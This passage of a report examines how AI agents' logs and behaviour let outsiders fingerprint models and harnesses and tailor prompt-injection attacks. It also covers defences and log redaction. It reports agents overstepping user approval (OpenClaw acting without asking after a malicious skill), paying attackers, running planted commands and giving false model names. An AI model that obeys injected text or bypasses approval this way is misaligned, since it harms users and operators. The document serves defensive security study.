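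With this adjustment, Qwen3.6-27B solved 35 of the 89 tasks (39.33%), up from 30 (33.71%). Training the same model on the same traces raised its total only to 32. Gemma-4-31B-IT also improved, from 20.22% to 25.84%, as did GPT-OSS-20B, from 3.37% to 10.11%. GPT-5.6 Sol itself averaged 54.49%.

Five extra tasks is a modest gain on a test where the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. All three models improved, which makes pure luck less likely. However, the traces came from tasks in the test, so they may have helped with those tasks rather than made the models more capable in general. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method on new tasks.

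REVEAL transfers ability from one model to another and has no effect on the agent that produced the traces. Du and colleagues call their adjustment steering, but they steer a model they run themselves, with full access to its activations. An outsider has no such access to the refund shop's agent and could influence it only through its inputs. REVEAL still matters to operators because it gives competitors a reason to want an agent's traces, even if they never intend to attack the agent.

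### What a log cannot show

A rule doesn't show up in a log until a case triggers it. Suppose the shop has a special instruction that applies to one claim in 1,000. With 199 runs, an outsider could expect to estimate the refund limit to within about a dollar, but would have an 82% chance of never seeing the instruction applied.

An attacker can't recover everything in a skill, even by choosing every task. Tsai and colleagues prove that if two skills produce the same results and visible traces for every possible series of tasks, no attacker can tell them apart. If both skills are equally likely, the attacker has only a 50% chance of guessing the right one. An unused paragraph in a skill file therefore can't be reconstructed this way, although anyone who obtains the file can read it.

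Logs also don't contain the model's weights. A trace may name the model, which an outsider could then rent. If the operator has trained a private version, the log provides examples of its behaviour, but many sets of weights could produce the same text. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying the traces in models whose weights they already had.

The reasons in a decision trace may not be what caused the action. Before it pays for the teapot, the refund agent might write that it is approving the claim because the customer sent a photo of the crack. The model generated that explanation, and the agent might have paid without the photo. The experiments on skills don't resolve this, because they measure whether a copied procedure works, not whether the original agent's explanations were accurate. An outsider can test this explanation by finding or submitting similar claims without a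 photo. If the agent pays those too, it doesn't require a photo.

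## Identifying an agent when the text is hidden

If the refund shop deletes all message text from its logs, along with the tools' arguments and results, an outsider can no longer read a complaint or see how much the agent paid. The teapot trace still shows the five-second timeout and the repeated payment request, which could help identify the agent. A different model might have checked the order first or asked the customer to wait. A different harness might have given up after two seconds or let the model run several tool calls at once.

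Fingerprinting means identifying the model or harness behind an agent from behaviour like this. It is unnecessary for many logs, because OpenTelemetry's defaults include the model's name. It is useful when the operator has removed the name, or when the outsider has no log and sees only the agent's effects on a website or a network.

### Errors and repairs

*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a test for catching providers that advertise one model and secretly run another. The tester asks the agent to copy an unusual string, such as an identifier containing an invisible character, into a tool's argument. Model families divide such strings into tokens differently, and some divisions make copying errors more likely.

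The test has five steps:

1. Before the test, a search program looks for strings that the advertised model copies correctly and the other candidates often get wrong. It favours strings that the candidates divide in different places.
2. The tester tells the agent to call a tool with one of these strings, preserving every character.
3. A parser, the program that checks the argument's format, accepts or rejects the call. One misplaced line break is enough for a rejection.
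4. After a rejection, the harness returns the error to the model, which tries again until it succeeds or runs out of retries.
5. AgentTrace notes the first outcome and each repair, such as shortening the string or escaping a character (marking it so that the parser accepts it). It then calculates which candidate was most likely to produce that sequence.

The calculation uses a Markov chain, a description of a sequence in which the probability of each step depends only on the step before it. Here the probabilities also depend on the first outcome. Zhao and colleagues estimated them separately for each candidate from 50 practice strings. The probability that a candidate produces a given trace is:

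P(first outcome) × P(first repair, given that outcome) × P(second repair, given the first repair and that outcome) × …

Two hypothetical models, A and B, are equally likely to fail the first call with the same error. The agent under test fails with that error, shortens the string, fails again and then escapes the character.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortens the string first | 60% | 30% |
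| Escapes the character after shortening | 20% | 70% |
| Does both in that order | 12% | 21% |

Model B produces this sequence 1.75 times as often as model A, although A is more likely to start by shortening. One trace is weak evidence, but B would be about 270 times as likely as A to produce ten independent traces like it. AgentTrace divides the logarithm of each string's probability by the number of repairs, then adds the results across all the strings. The division keeps one long run of failures from dominating the total.

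Zhao and colleagues tested six candidates, so a random guess would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Strings sent | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications | 65.2% | 78.4% | 86.5% | 92.8% | 96.0% |

A version that counted the repairs but ignored their order reached 77.0% accuracy. A version that used only the first outcome reached 66.8%, close to the score from always identifying the model family and then guessing at random between its members. The candidates included two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, and the models in each pair divide text identically. Adding the repair sequence raised accuracy within the pairs from 50% to 93% for Llama and 97% for Qwen. The smaller Llama model often kept cutting the string and failing again, while the larger one more often escaped the character and succeeded.

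Zhao and colleagues tested AgentTrace after telling every substitute model to claim to be GPT-4o, the advertised model. AgentTrace's accuracy stayed above 94% under three different system prompts, while a classifier based on writing style identified only 29.6% of the models correctly.

The 96.0% result comes from favourable conditions. All six candidates are older models that ran in the same harness with the same tools. The tester chose the strings and could see the tool arguments and the parser's errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a harness could suppress some of the differences by formatting arguments itself or removing invisible characters. A harness that ended the session after one failure would leave no repairs to compare.

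### Clicks and pauses

A website can collect evidence about a visiting agent without giving it any instructions. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used a small script inside each page to record agents' clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and page changes. They gave 14 models the same harness and 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, then trained a classifier on half the tasks and tested it on a quarter. The classifier used 41 measurements, including the average time between clicks and how widely clicks spread across the screen.

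Lugoloobi and colleagues report results as F1, which combines precision (the share of traces attributed to a model that came from it) and recall (the share of that model's traces that the classifier found). Their headline figure of 96% is for one easily recognised model, Seed-2.0-Lite. The average across all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks. The lowest score for any model was 45%, while guessing would score about 7%.

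The average F1 for identifying an agent rose from 27% after ten recorded events to 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, compared with 75% for complete traces.

Timing was the strongest signal, especially how much an agent's pauses varied and how long it waited before its first action. Random delays between actions sharply reduced the score of a classifier trained on normal traces. After retraining on delayed traces, the classifier recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on what the agents did.

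Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether the pauses reflected the speed of the server rather than the model. They ran three of the models on two inference engines, the programs that serve a model's responses. A classifier trained on one engine still scored 83% to 84% on the other. With all timing measurements removed, it scored 70% to 73%, about twice what guessing among three models would achieve. An operator who deleted the times from a log would therefore weaken the fingerprint but might not remove it.

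### Agent products and their traffic

Agents that share a model can behave differently if their harnesses differ. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested six web agents on a site they built, running each agent 30 times. Three of the agents (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. Skyvern filled in forms without producing any keystrokes. Of the six agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked a button that appeared when the pointer moved over a panel.

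Kang and colleagues used behaviour in the browser to identify every run correctly, including those by human volunteers. Request timing alone gave 85.7% accuracy in a test that also included three conventional web crawlers. The technical details of the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents' connections were almost identical, and only mouse movements and keystrokes separated these agents reliably.

The perfect score comes from a narrow test. Kang and colleagues designed the pages to bring out differences between the agents, gave every agent the same instructions, and trained the classifier on 29 runs of each agent before testing it on the remaining run. They didn't test the classifier on later versions of the agents or on other websites.

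An eavesdropper on a network sees even less than a website does, because encryption hides the text that passes between a user and an agent. It doesn't hide the size and timing of the data packets. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) give the example of an image-creating agent, which sends a short description, pauses and then transfers a large file. They divided recorded traffic into short intervals, counted the packets and bytes in each, and trained a neural network on these counts.

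The network was 86.7% accurate at identifying which of 50 specialised agents produced the traffic, and 94.1% accurate at identifying which of five categories of activity the agent was performing. Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts to trigger each agent's main function, because an email-writing agent that answers a casual health question may leave no distinctive pattern. Accuracy could therefore be lower for people who use the agents less predictably.

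These results concern identifying agents designed for particular tasks, not the models inside them. Knowing which agents someone uses can also reveal information about that person. Zhang and colleagues inferred each person's occupation, out of 12 categories, based on the mix of agents they preferred. For 49 volunteers, the correct category was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time.

### Decoys for attacking agents

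Fingerprinting can also help defenders. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services to identify agents that attack computer systems. The defender can't read the attacking agent's messages or send it prompts, and sees only the requests and commands that reach the decoy. Each decoy therefore offers something worth stealing, such as access keys, and requires the agent to supply information to get it.

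Two of the decoys prompt the agent to name its model and write routine documents, such as a plan for a software change. The defender's system takes the first plausible model name the agent gives. Agents gave at least one false name, often that of a retired model, in about a third of runs across all the decoys that prompt for one, so the system ignores a list of common false answers. If no valid name remains, it compares the agent's writing with samples from known models.

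This method identified the correct model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs. Most of that success came from agents naming themselves. Those names alone identified the model in 88% of runs on one decoy and 90% on the other. The agents' writing alone identified it in 36% to 54% of runs, compared with about 7% for guessing. Pasquini and colleagues also told some agents to give a false name, which made the names unreliable, but the writing still contained useful evidence.

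Another decoy identifies the harness without asking the agent anything. It runs three tests:

- **Secret masking.** The decoy shows the agent three passwords or access tokens in different formats. Some harnesses hide part of a secret before the model reads it. Hermes Agent masks both tokens but not the password, OpenClaw masks the password and one token, and OpenCode and Claude Code mask nothing. The decoy records which secret the agent tries to use and whether it is complete.
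- **Time limits.** The decoy waits 150 seconds before answering a request. Harnesses differ in when they cancel the request or let the model continue with other work.
- **Parallel calls.** The decoy checks whether several requests arrive together or each one waits for the previous answer.

Pasquini and colleagues identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs they had clear evidence, and they identified the harness correctly every time. In another 47% they relied on weaker evidence that the model could also have produced, for example by setting its own time limit. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so some of its apparent harness behaviour may have come from the model.

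Masking protects a secret, but the pattern of what it hides and what it leaves visible can identify the software that did the masking. The placeholders in a redacted log could likewise identify the software that redacted it.

### Models and harnesses outside the test

A classifier that must choose from a fixed list will always be wrong about a model that isn't on it. If half the agents an outsider encounters run unlisted models, a classifier with 96% accuracy on listed ones will be right 48% of the time. Zhao and colleagues didn't test AgentTrace on unlisted models.

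Lugoloobi and colleagues tested the classifier on unfamiliar models by leaving out one model at a time during training. They then measured how often it rated a trace from the missing model as less familiar than one from a known model, where 50% is chance. Most models scored above 60%, and GPT-5.4 reached 84% on one set of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite, which the classifier recognised very well when it was included in training, scored only 38% on another set, meaning the classifier usually rated its traces as more familiar than those of the models it had trained on.

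Changing the harness caused a larger problem. In a test with six models, the classifier scored 80% to 83% when training and testing used the same harness, but only 10% to 21% when they used different ones. Guessing would score about 17%. Training on traces from both harnesses raised the score to between 74% and 81%. The classifier also transferred poorly between Wikipedia and Amazon, scoring 26% to 30% with 14 models.

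An outsider can reduce these problems by collecting more examples. Retraining the classifier took Lugoloobi and colleagues about three seconds, while collecting all the main traces took about three days and cost $2,890 in model fees. A company or a serious attacker could afford that, but would also need access to the same harness or a good imitation of it. An operator that kept its own custom harness private would be harder to fingerprint this way.

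Two of Pasquini and colleagues' methods depend less on examples. An agent can name a model that the defender has never seen. The harness rules come from reading the source code of about 20 harnesses, so they may work on a harness that has never attacked the decoy. Both still work only if the agent encounters a service that the defender designed.

### Readers of a redacted log

None of the five studies tests whether someone could identify an agent from an operator's redacted log alone. Such a log would lack much of the evidence the studies use.

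| Method | Main evidence | What remains after the operator removes text, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Errors and repairs | Error types and the number of retries, but not what the model changed |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Browser actions and pauses | Timing and the order of actions, if the harness logs each action |
| Kang and colleagues | Mouse, keyboard and connection details | Timing; the rest is mainly in the website's records |
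| Zhang and colleagues | Packet sizes and timing | Durations and token counts, which may form similar patterns |
| Pasquini and colleagues, for models | Declared names and writing | Neither |
| Pasquini and colleagues, for harnesses | Masking, time limits and parallel calls | Time limits and overlapping calls |

A log reader must also wait for informative events. AgentTrace deliberately causes errors, but the refund agent may complete hundreds of ordinary claims without a malformed tool call. When one occurs, a log without arguments shows that the second attempt worked, but not whether the model shortened the string or escaped a character. AgentTrace's 96.0% accuracy therefore can't be used to estimate how accurate a log reader would be.

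The log's reader has some advantages over a website or an eavesdropper. A log can cover thousands of runs, list every tool by name and separate the time spent on each model call from the time spent on each tool. These details may be enough to identify a model or harness, but none of the five studies measures how often they are.

### Identity and business rules

Identifying the model doesn't reveal the operator's instructions. None of these studies recovers a system prompt or a business rule such as the $50 refund limit. AgentTrace identifies models almost equally well under different system prompts, so it is useful for detecting a substitute model but reveals little about the prompt.

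Instructions can still affect metadata. Lugoloobi and colleagues told four models to follow a standard shopping procedure that specified, for example, the order in which to inspect results. A classifier trained to identify the models from traces produced under the original prompt fell from 92% to 44%, so the instructions had clearly changed the agents' behaviour. Retraining on the new traces raised the score to 96%. The experiment did not test whether anyone could work out the procedure from the traces.

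Knowing the model and harness would still help an outsider who wants to find those rules. They could run the same combination and discount its default behavior, look up the harness's default time limits, or choose injections that suit the model. Metadata can also help identify people. For example, the number of rows a query returns can help single out a customer.

Customers may not need a fingerprint to find the refund limit. They know the amounts of their own claims, so they can narrow the limit down from a log of tool names, whichever model made the decisions.

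## Using reconstructed knowledge to steer an agent

An outsider who has worked out how the refund agent behaves still has to give it some input, such as an ordinary claim with carefully chosen details or an indirect prompt injection hidden in text the agent reads. A log lets the outsider do much of the preparation in private, where failed attempts don't alert the shop.

### What each piece of knowledge contributes

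Planted text can only work if it reaches the model, so the outsider has to put it somewhere the agent reads. *LivePI* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, lists common places, including emails, group chats, files, web pages and code repositories. A trace shows which inputs a particular agent reads, such as the delivery notes at the refund shop.

The agent's tools determine what an attacker can achieve. The refund agent can pay out money and send email, but it can't change a delivery address, so an injected instruction to change one would fail. According to *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025), the high-impact targets in coding agents are the tools that run commands and access files.

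Two tools can also do more damage together than either alone. Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated this with an agent connected to GitHub. An instruction in a public bug report led the agent to read the owner's private repositories and then publish private data in a public pull request. A trace of the agent using both abilities for legitimate work would show an outsider that this route exists.

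Planted text is more believable if it resembles what the agent normally reads. One attack in *LivePI* uses a fake email chain to make a request for the user's email summary look like part of an approved workflow. *SOPE*, a paper on stealing private data through agents' tools, explains that many earlier attacks used rigid templates unrelated to the agent's task, so defences flagged them easily. A trace gives the outsider real examples to imitate, such as the usual wording of a delivery note or the layout of a tool's results.

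An outsider who knows what triggers approval, such as a refund claim above $50, knows how to avoid a human check. In some agents, the model decides when to ask for approval, and planted text can influence that decision. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant, with a malicious skill. OpenClaw at first asked the user before every action. After the skill's description was changed to emphasise autonomy, OpenClaw noted that the description was probably an attack but kept running commands without waiting for the user.

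An outsider who learns the model's name from the log can rehearse attacks on that model. If the log omits the name, the outsider may be able to infer it from the agent's errors and repairs, as Zhao and colleagues did. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, often obeyed text posing as an urgent order from an administrator, while GPT-5 usually ignored such orders. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 looked like normal business documents or presented the harmful action as something the user's task required.

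An attack rehearsed on the wrong model may fail against the real agent. Hofer and colleagues used a computer search to find strings of text that made Qwen3-4B follow injected instructions, then tried the same strings on other models. The strings worked in 22% to 36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, but in less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the better of two sets of strings worked in 7.7% of attempts.

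An attacker can also study the target's behavior directly. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to keep an agent working after it has finished its task. The program sends test queries to learn which kinds of pressure affect the agent, and it diagnoses and revises failed attempts. It made eight agents take an average of 3.57 times as many steps as normal.

Some of this knowledge may be available without a log. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), which covers attacks on production agents, assumes that the attacker can inspect the public tool interface but can't see the private instructions. For an agent like that, the attacker mainly learns private rules from the log, such as the $50 limit.

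### Splitting a refund claim

Suppose a customer falsely claims that four $45 serving dishes from one order arrived broken. A single claim for $180 would exceed the $50 limit and go to a member of staff. The customer knows the limit, from a leaked system prompt or by inferring it from earlier decisions, so they submit four separate claims for $45.

The claims contain no hidden instructions, so a prompt injection filter has nothing to detect. The model follows its system prompt each time, because each claim is below $50. The weakness is in the rule, which applies to each claim separately.

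The shop could tell the model to add up earlier claims, but the model might make a mistake, or planted text might persuade it to ignore the total. A limit in the payment service doesn't depend on the model. The service would keep its own record of refunds and pay a new one without staff approval only if:

Refunds already paid on the order + new refund ≤ $50

| Claim | Total paid with the prompt rule only | Total paid with the limit in the payment service |
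|---|---|---|
| First $45 | $45 | $45 |
| Second $45 | $90 | $45 (the service refuses, because the total would be $90) |
| Third $45 | $135 | $45 (refused) |
| Fourth $45 | $180 | $45 (refused) |

The total starts at zero, and the service accepts only refunds that keep it at or below $50. Automatic refunds on one order therefore can't add up to more than $50, regardless of what the customer learned from the log or which refunds the model submits.

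When the service checks the limit, it has to count payments still in progress, or two simultaneous requests could both pass. Staff have to approve larger refunds through a channel the agent can't use, because otherwise an injection could make the agent claim someone had approved them. The limit should also apply per order rather than per conversation, since a customer can easily start a new conversation.

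The same limit would prevent a double refund for the teapot, because the retry would bring the total to $76. But the limit doesn't detect lies, so the customer with the serving dishes would still receive $45, and someone with several orders could try the same lie on each. Honest customers with two broken items might also have to wait for staff.

Splitting a payment can make an injection more convincing too. In one of Hofer and colleagues' successful attacks on GPT-5, the planted text looked like a bill, with a note that the bank capped each transfer at $10,000 and instructions to pay in three parts. GPT-5 remarked that the account number looked unusual and asked for confirmation, but still used the attacker's payment details. Someone with a leaked log could cite a real cap instead of inventing one, as this attacker did.

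### The value of knowing names

To measure how much knowledge helps an attacker, an experiment has to change only what the attacker knows. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) varied the attacker's knowledge of the user's and the model's names. They tested a banking agent running GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents at work. The planted text asked the agent to email the user's personal data to the attacker. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's chosen action.

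| Names in the planted text | Attack success rate | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.69% | |
| Wrong user name | 11.1% | −1.59 |
| Wrong model name | 11.1% | −1.59 |
| Correct model name | 14.25% | +1.56 |
| Correct user name | 15.8% | +3.11 |
| Both correct | 16.79% | +4.10 |

The combined gain is 4.1 percentage points, or about a third more successful attacks, though the paper describes it as 4.1%. A wrong model name lowers the success rate about as much as a correct one raises it, so guessing the model helps only if the guess is right more than half the time. A guess at the user's name needs to be right only about one time in three. An attacker with a trace that contains both names doesn't need to guess.

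The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Alizadeh and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison. Their main experiment combined 16 banking tasks with four injections, for a total of 64 combinations. On a set of that size, 4.1 points would be only two or three successful attacks.

The type of data requested made a much larger difference. Planted text succeeded in 93% of attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it requested personal data other than the password, and in none when it requested only the password. An outsider could use a log to find out which data an agent handles and, if the log records refusals, which requests to avoid.

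### Watching the agent's tool calls

VeriGrey is a program developers can use to find weaknesses in their own agents, but it also helps estimate how much an attacker would gain from seeing tool calls. It plants a standard injection in a tool result, runs the agent and records which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what arguments. A language model then uses this record to rewrite the injection. If a version makes the agent use a new tool or a new sequence of tools, VeriGrey keeps that version and tries more variations of it, even if the attack failed.

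The record is useful to an attacker because it shows why an attack failed. If the agent ignored the planted text, the text may need a more convincing explanation, but if the agent tried to obey and used the wrong command, the text may need clearer instructions. Someone who saw only that the attack failed couldn't tell which part to change.

Zhang and colleagues compared VeriGrey with a search that didn't use the tool calls. They used AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with an average of 8.7 attacker goals each. Each method could run the agent up to 100 times per task. The results are the share of goals each method achieved at least once, so they are not comparable with a success rate per attempt.

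| Model | Search without tool calls | VeriGrey | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

Tool calls explain only part of the difference. Unlike the other search, VeriGrey also makes the attacker's goal look like a necessary step in the user's task. Zhang and colleagues switched off each feature separately with GPT-4.1. VeriGrey achieved 59.6% of the goals without the tool calls, a drop of 11.1 points, and 44.0% without the link to the user's task. The paper reports the second drop as 25.8 points, but its totals differ by 26.7.

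Tool calls helped most with difficult goals, which often take many steps. VeriGrey achieved 43.3% of these goals with the tool calls and 21.6% without them. A full trace could help an attacker because it contains both the tool sequence and the user's request.

In a smaller test on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, VeriGrey achieved nine of ten goals and the other search achieved six. The three extra goals involved files outside the project folder. Gemini CLI restricted many of its tools to that folder, but not its command line. For one goal, VeriGrey twice got the agent to cooperate, but the agent failed to complete the attack. The agent tried a new command on each attempt, and eventually one worked.

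VeriGrey has access to the result of every attempt, which an outsider with an old log lacks. A business customer who can view the metadata of their own cases is closer to having that access. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) considers a more limited attacker, who studies records of earlier attacks and then has one attempt with no feedback. Even this attacker has past attacks to learn from, while a log of ordinary refunds may contain none.

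How much this knowledge helped depended on the agent's defences. Zhang and colleagues tested several with GPT-4.1 on about a third of the tasks. Repeating the user's request after every tool call reduced the other search's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. Selecting the tools needed for the task in advance and blocking the rest was more effective. It reduced VeriGrey's success rate to 17.4% and the other search's to 12.8%, which cut VeriGrey's advantage from 28.5 points to 4.6. Like the limit in the payment service, this restriction still applies after an injection has redirected the model.

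### Why access to the weights may not help

Hofer and colleagues compared an attacker who had the model's weights with one who could only run the agent and observe its behavior. The first attacker used GCG, a method that calculates which small changes to a text would make the model more likely to comply with a request. The second used TAP, in which one language model writes injections, another scores the agent's responses, and the search continues from the most promising injections.

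Both methods attacked Qwen3-4B on 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. With injections meant to work across many tasks, TAP had an attack success rate of 45.2%, compared with 24.1% for GCG. The rates barely changed when the attacker knew the exact task, at 44.6% for TAP and 23.0% for GCG.

GCG needs the model's weights to calculate a gradient, which estimates how the output would respond to small changes in the input. But text doesn't change in small steps, and replacing a single word can completely change the model's response. In a test on two of AgentDojo's four areas, GCG's use of the weights didn't improve its attacks. Choosing replacements at random worked in about 33% of attempts, compared with about 25% for choices based on the gradient.

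TAP used GPT-5 to write its injections, and GPT-5 could invent a plausible notice or business document. When GPT-5-mini wrote them instead, the success rate of TAP's general-purpose injections fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG's. The attacker's writing ability therefore mattered more in this test than access to the weights.

With TAP, too, the model writing the injections saw the agent's reply and any tool calls after each attempt. Hofer and colleagues also assumed that both attackers knew the prompt templates and tool schemas. Their result is compatible with VeriGrey's because the more successful method in each study could see what the agent did. The 45.2% therefore comes from an attacker that already had much of the knowledge an outsider might get from a log.

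The finding that knowing the exact task didn't help seems to conflict with VeriGrey's results. One likely reason is that Qwen3-4B often followed a generic instruction on the first attempt, so extra detail had little room to improve the results. GPT-5 was harder to steer, and TAP's general-purpose injections succeeded against it only 4.7% of the time. Those injections were developed on office, banking and messaging tasks, and they never worked on GPT-5 in travel tasks. Knowing what kind of work an agent does may therefore help against a stronger model, even if the attacker doesn't know the exact task.

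### Agents that read logs

Some companies use agents to read logs, find the cause of software errors and fix them. This gives outsiders another way to get text to an agent, because applications often record the text that caused an error. If the refund shop used such an agent, a customer could write a delivery note that the order system failed to process, and the agent might read the note in the error log, even if the customer had no access to the log.

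*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models with 32 malicious entries placed in realistic cloud logs and error reports. Each model acted as an agent that could read the logs and request commands, and saw every entry five times, making 160 trials per model. The main measure was how often the first dangerous command the model requested exactly matched the planted one. Shah repeated the test with an instruction to report problems without fixing them.

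| Model | Requested the planted command | Requested any dangerous command | Detected the injection | Requested the planted command when told not to fix anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 0% |
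| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never requested a planted command, but it requested other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials with malicious logs. It requested no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 requested dangerous commands in 15.6% of trials with malicious logs and 18% of trials with harmless logs, so its requests may have had little to do with the injections.

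The format of the planted text made a large difference. GPT-4o resisted an obvious injection in all five trials but followed one that cited a fake operating procedure in all five. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 entries and Google's detected none, although both detected the same text outside a log. An outsider who had read the company's real logs could cite a genuine procedure, which might be more convincing, but Shah didn't test that.

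The LogJack benchmark's software intercepted every command before it could run. Shah recommends giving agents only the tools they need, requiring a person to confirm changes, and checking each proposed command outside the model. These measures can stop a harmful command even if the log misleads the model.

The security company Tenet has also demonstrated this kind of attack on agents connected to commercial products from Cloudflare, DataDog and Sentry, as described in SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. In the Cloudflare attack, the outsider planted text in a web request, which Cloudflare blocked and logged. An agent later read the text in the log and changed the settings that direct a website's visitors and email.

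The Cloudflare attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the model that never requested a planted command in Shah's test. The two tests used different harnesses and different planted text, so a model's score on one benchmark isn't enough to conclude that a product using that model is safe.

For the other two services, Tenet found more than 2,700 DataDog tokens and nearly 2,400 Sentry addresses exposed in places such as public web pages. Outsiders can use these to add false entries to a company's logs, but not to read existing ones. Tenet also identified at least 48 organisations whose Cloudflare setup might be vulnerable, but SC Media doesn't report that anyone had attacked them.

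### Logging tools that send data out

An attacker can also use a logging tool to get data out of an agent. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The attacker runs one of the tool servers the user has connected and uses a tool description on it to instruct the agent to call the attacker's logging tool after its last legitimate tool call. The call can include the user's request, the name of the last service the agent used, that service's response and the agent's answer.

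Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B with five services, including GitHub and PayPal. In the 18 combinations of model and service where the agent's tools worked properly, the attack succeeded in 62.64% to 100% of runs. In 16 of those, the share of user tasks the agent completed changed by no more than 6.63 percentage points, so a user who checked only whether the agent had finished the task might not notice the leak.

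The attacker doesn't need to know the system prompt or see an existing log. Each successful call gives them part of a new trace, which they could use to study the agent. The attack works only if the user has connected the attacker's server and the harness allows the logging call without separate approval. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend that the software hosting the agent decide whether to authorise such additional calls.

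These experiments show what an attacker could do in a benchmark or a demonstration. None of the studies describes a real attack that started from a leaked log. Shah cites a real incident in which an attacker put destructive instructions for Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, into a code editor extension, but doesn't link it to a leaked log. An attack that did start from one could be hard to recognise. The refund shop would see four claims for $45, but its records wouldn't show whether the customer had read the limit, inferred it or guessed it.

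## How logs are redacted

Redaction means removing information from a log, replacing it, or making it less precise before someone else sees the log. Most redaction tools look for personal data and passwords, so they may remove the teapot customer's email address but leave the $50 refund limit. An operator who wants to hide how an agent works needs other methods.

### From the agent to the reader

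The operator can redact a record at each stage between its creation and its reader. The harness or a tracing library creates the record inside the application. It may then go to a collector, a separate program that processes and forwards records from many applications. A tracing product stores and displays the records, and the operator may later export some of them to a customer or supplier.

| Point | What the operator does | Who no longer sees the original | Where the original remains |
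|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Doesn't record the field | Everyone who reads the log | Outside the log, for example with the model provider |
| Application | Masks the field before sending the record | The collector, the tracing product and their readers | The application's memory and any other logs it writes |
| Collector | Filters or rewrites the field | The tracing product and its readers | The application and its connection to the collector |
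| Export | Transforms a copy for one recipient | That recipient | The tracing product's storage |
| Display | Hides the field on a page | People who can use only that page | The tracing product's storage |

A display filter offers the least protection. Anyone who steals the database gets the hidden field, and a customer who downloads an export might get it too if the export reads directly from storage.

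*Masking sensitive LLM data*, from the documentation for the tracing product Langfuse, recommends masking data in the application when it must not leave the application unmasked. A collector makes it easier to apply one policy to many services, but it receives the unmasked data, so the operator must secure both the collector and the connection to it. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, notes that a collector can still redact data before it leaves the operator's environment.

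The masking function that Langfuse recommends for Python changes only the copy of each trace sent to Langfuse. If the application also sends its traces to another product, that product gets an unmasked copy.

Companies that run Langfuse on their own servers can also have the server mask incoming records. According to Langfuse's *Data Masking*, the server saves each raw event to a storage bucket before it calls the masking service. Anyone with access to the bucket can therefore read the original data, even though the tracing pages show the masked version.

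The two functions also handle errors differently. If the Python function crashes, Langfuse drops the whole batch of records. If the masking service crashes or takes longer than half a second, the server by default logs a warning and processes the event unmasked. An operator can configure the server to drop the event instead.

### Current defaults

OpenTelemetry's conventions leave message text out unless the operator opts in, but tracing products don't all follow them.

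| Software | What it does with text by default | Redaction by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sends no traces; once the user enables them, they omit prompt text, tool inputs and tool content | The omission itself |
| Sentry | Collects prompts, system instructions, responses, and tool definitions, arguments and results | If the default scrubbers are on, they replace five kinds of value |
| Langfuse | Receives whatever text the application sends | None until the operator supplies a masking function or service |
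| LangSmith | Receives inputs and outputs | None until the operator configures it |
| Traceloop's library for OpenAI agents | Records prompts and completions | None; one setting turns off text recording |

Anthropic's Claude Code has separate switches for recording prompt text, tool inputs and tool content. Recording the complete system prompt also requires a more detailed beta mode. Claude Code ignores settings in a project's files that would turn on tracing, choose where traces are sent or capture text. Otherwise, an outsider could publish a project that sent a developer's traces to the outsider's server.

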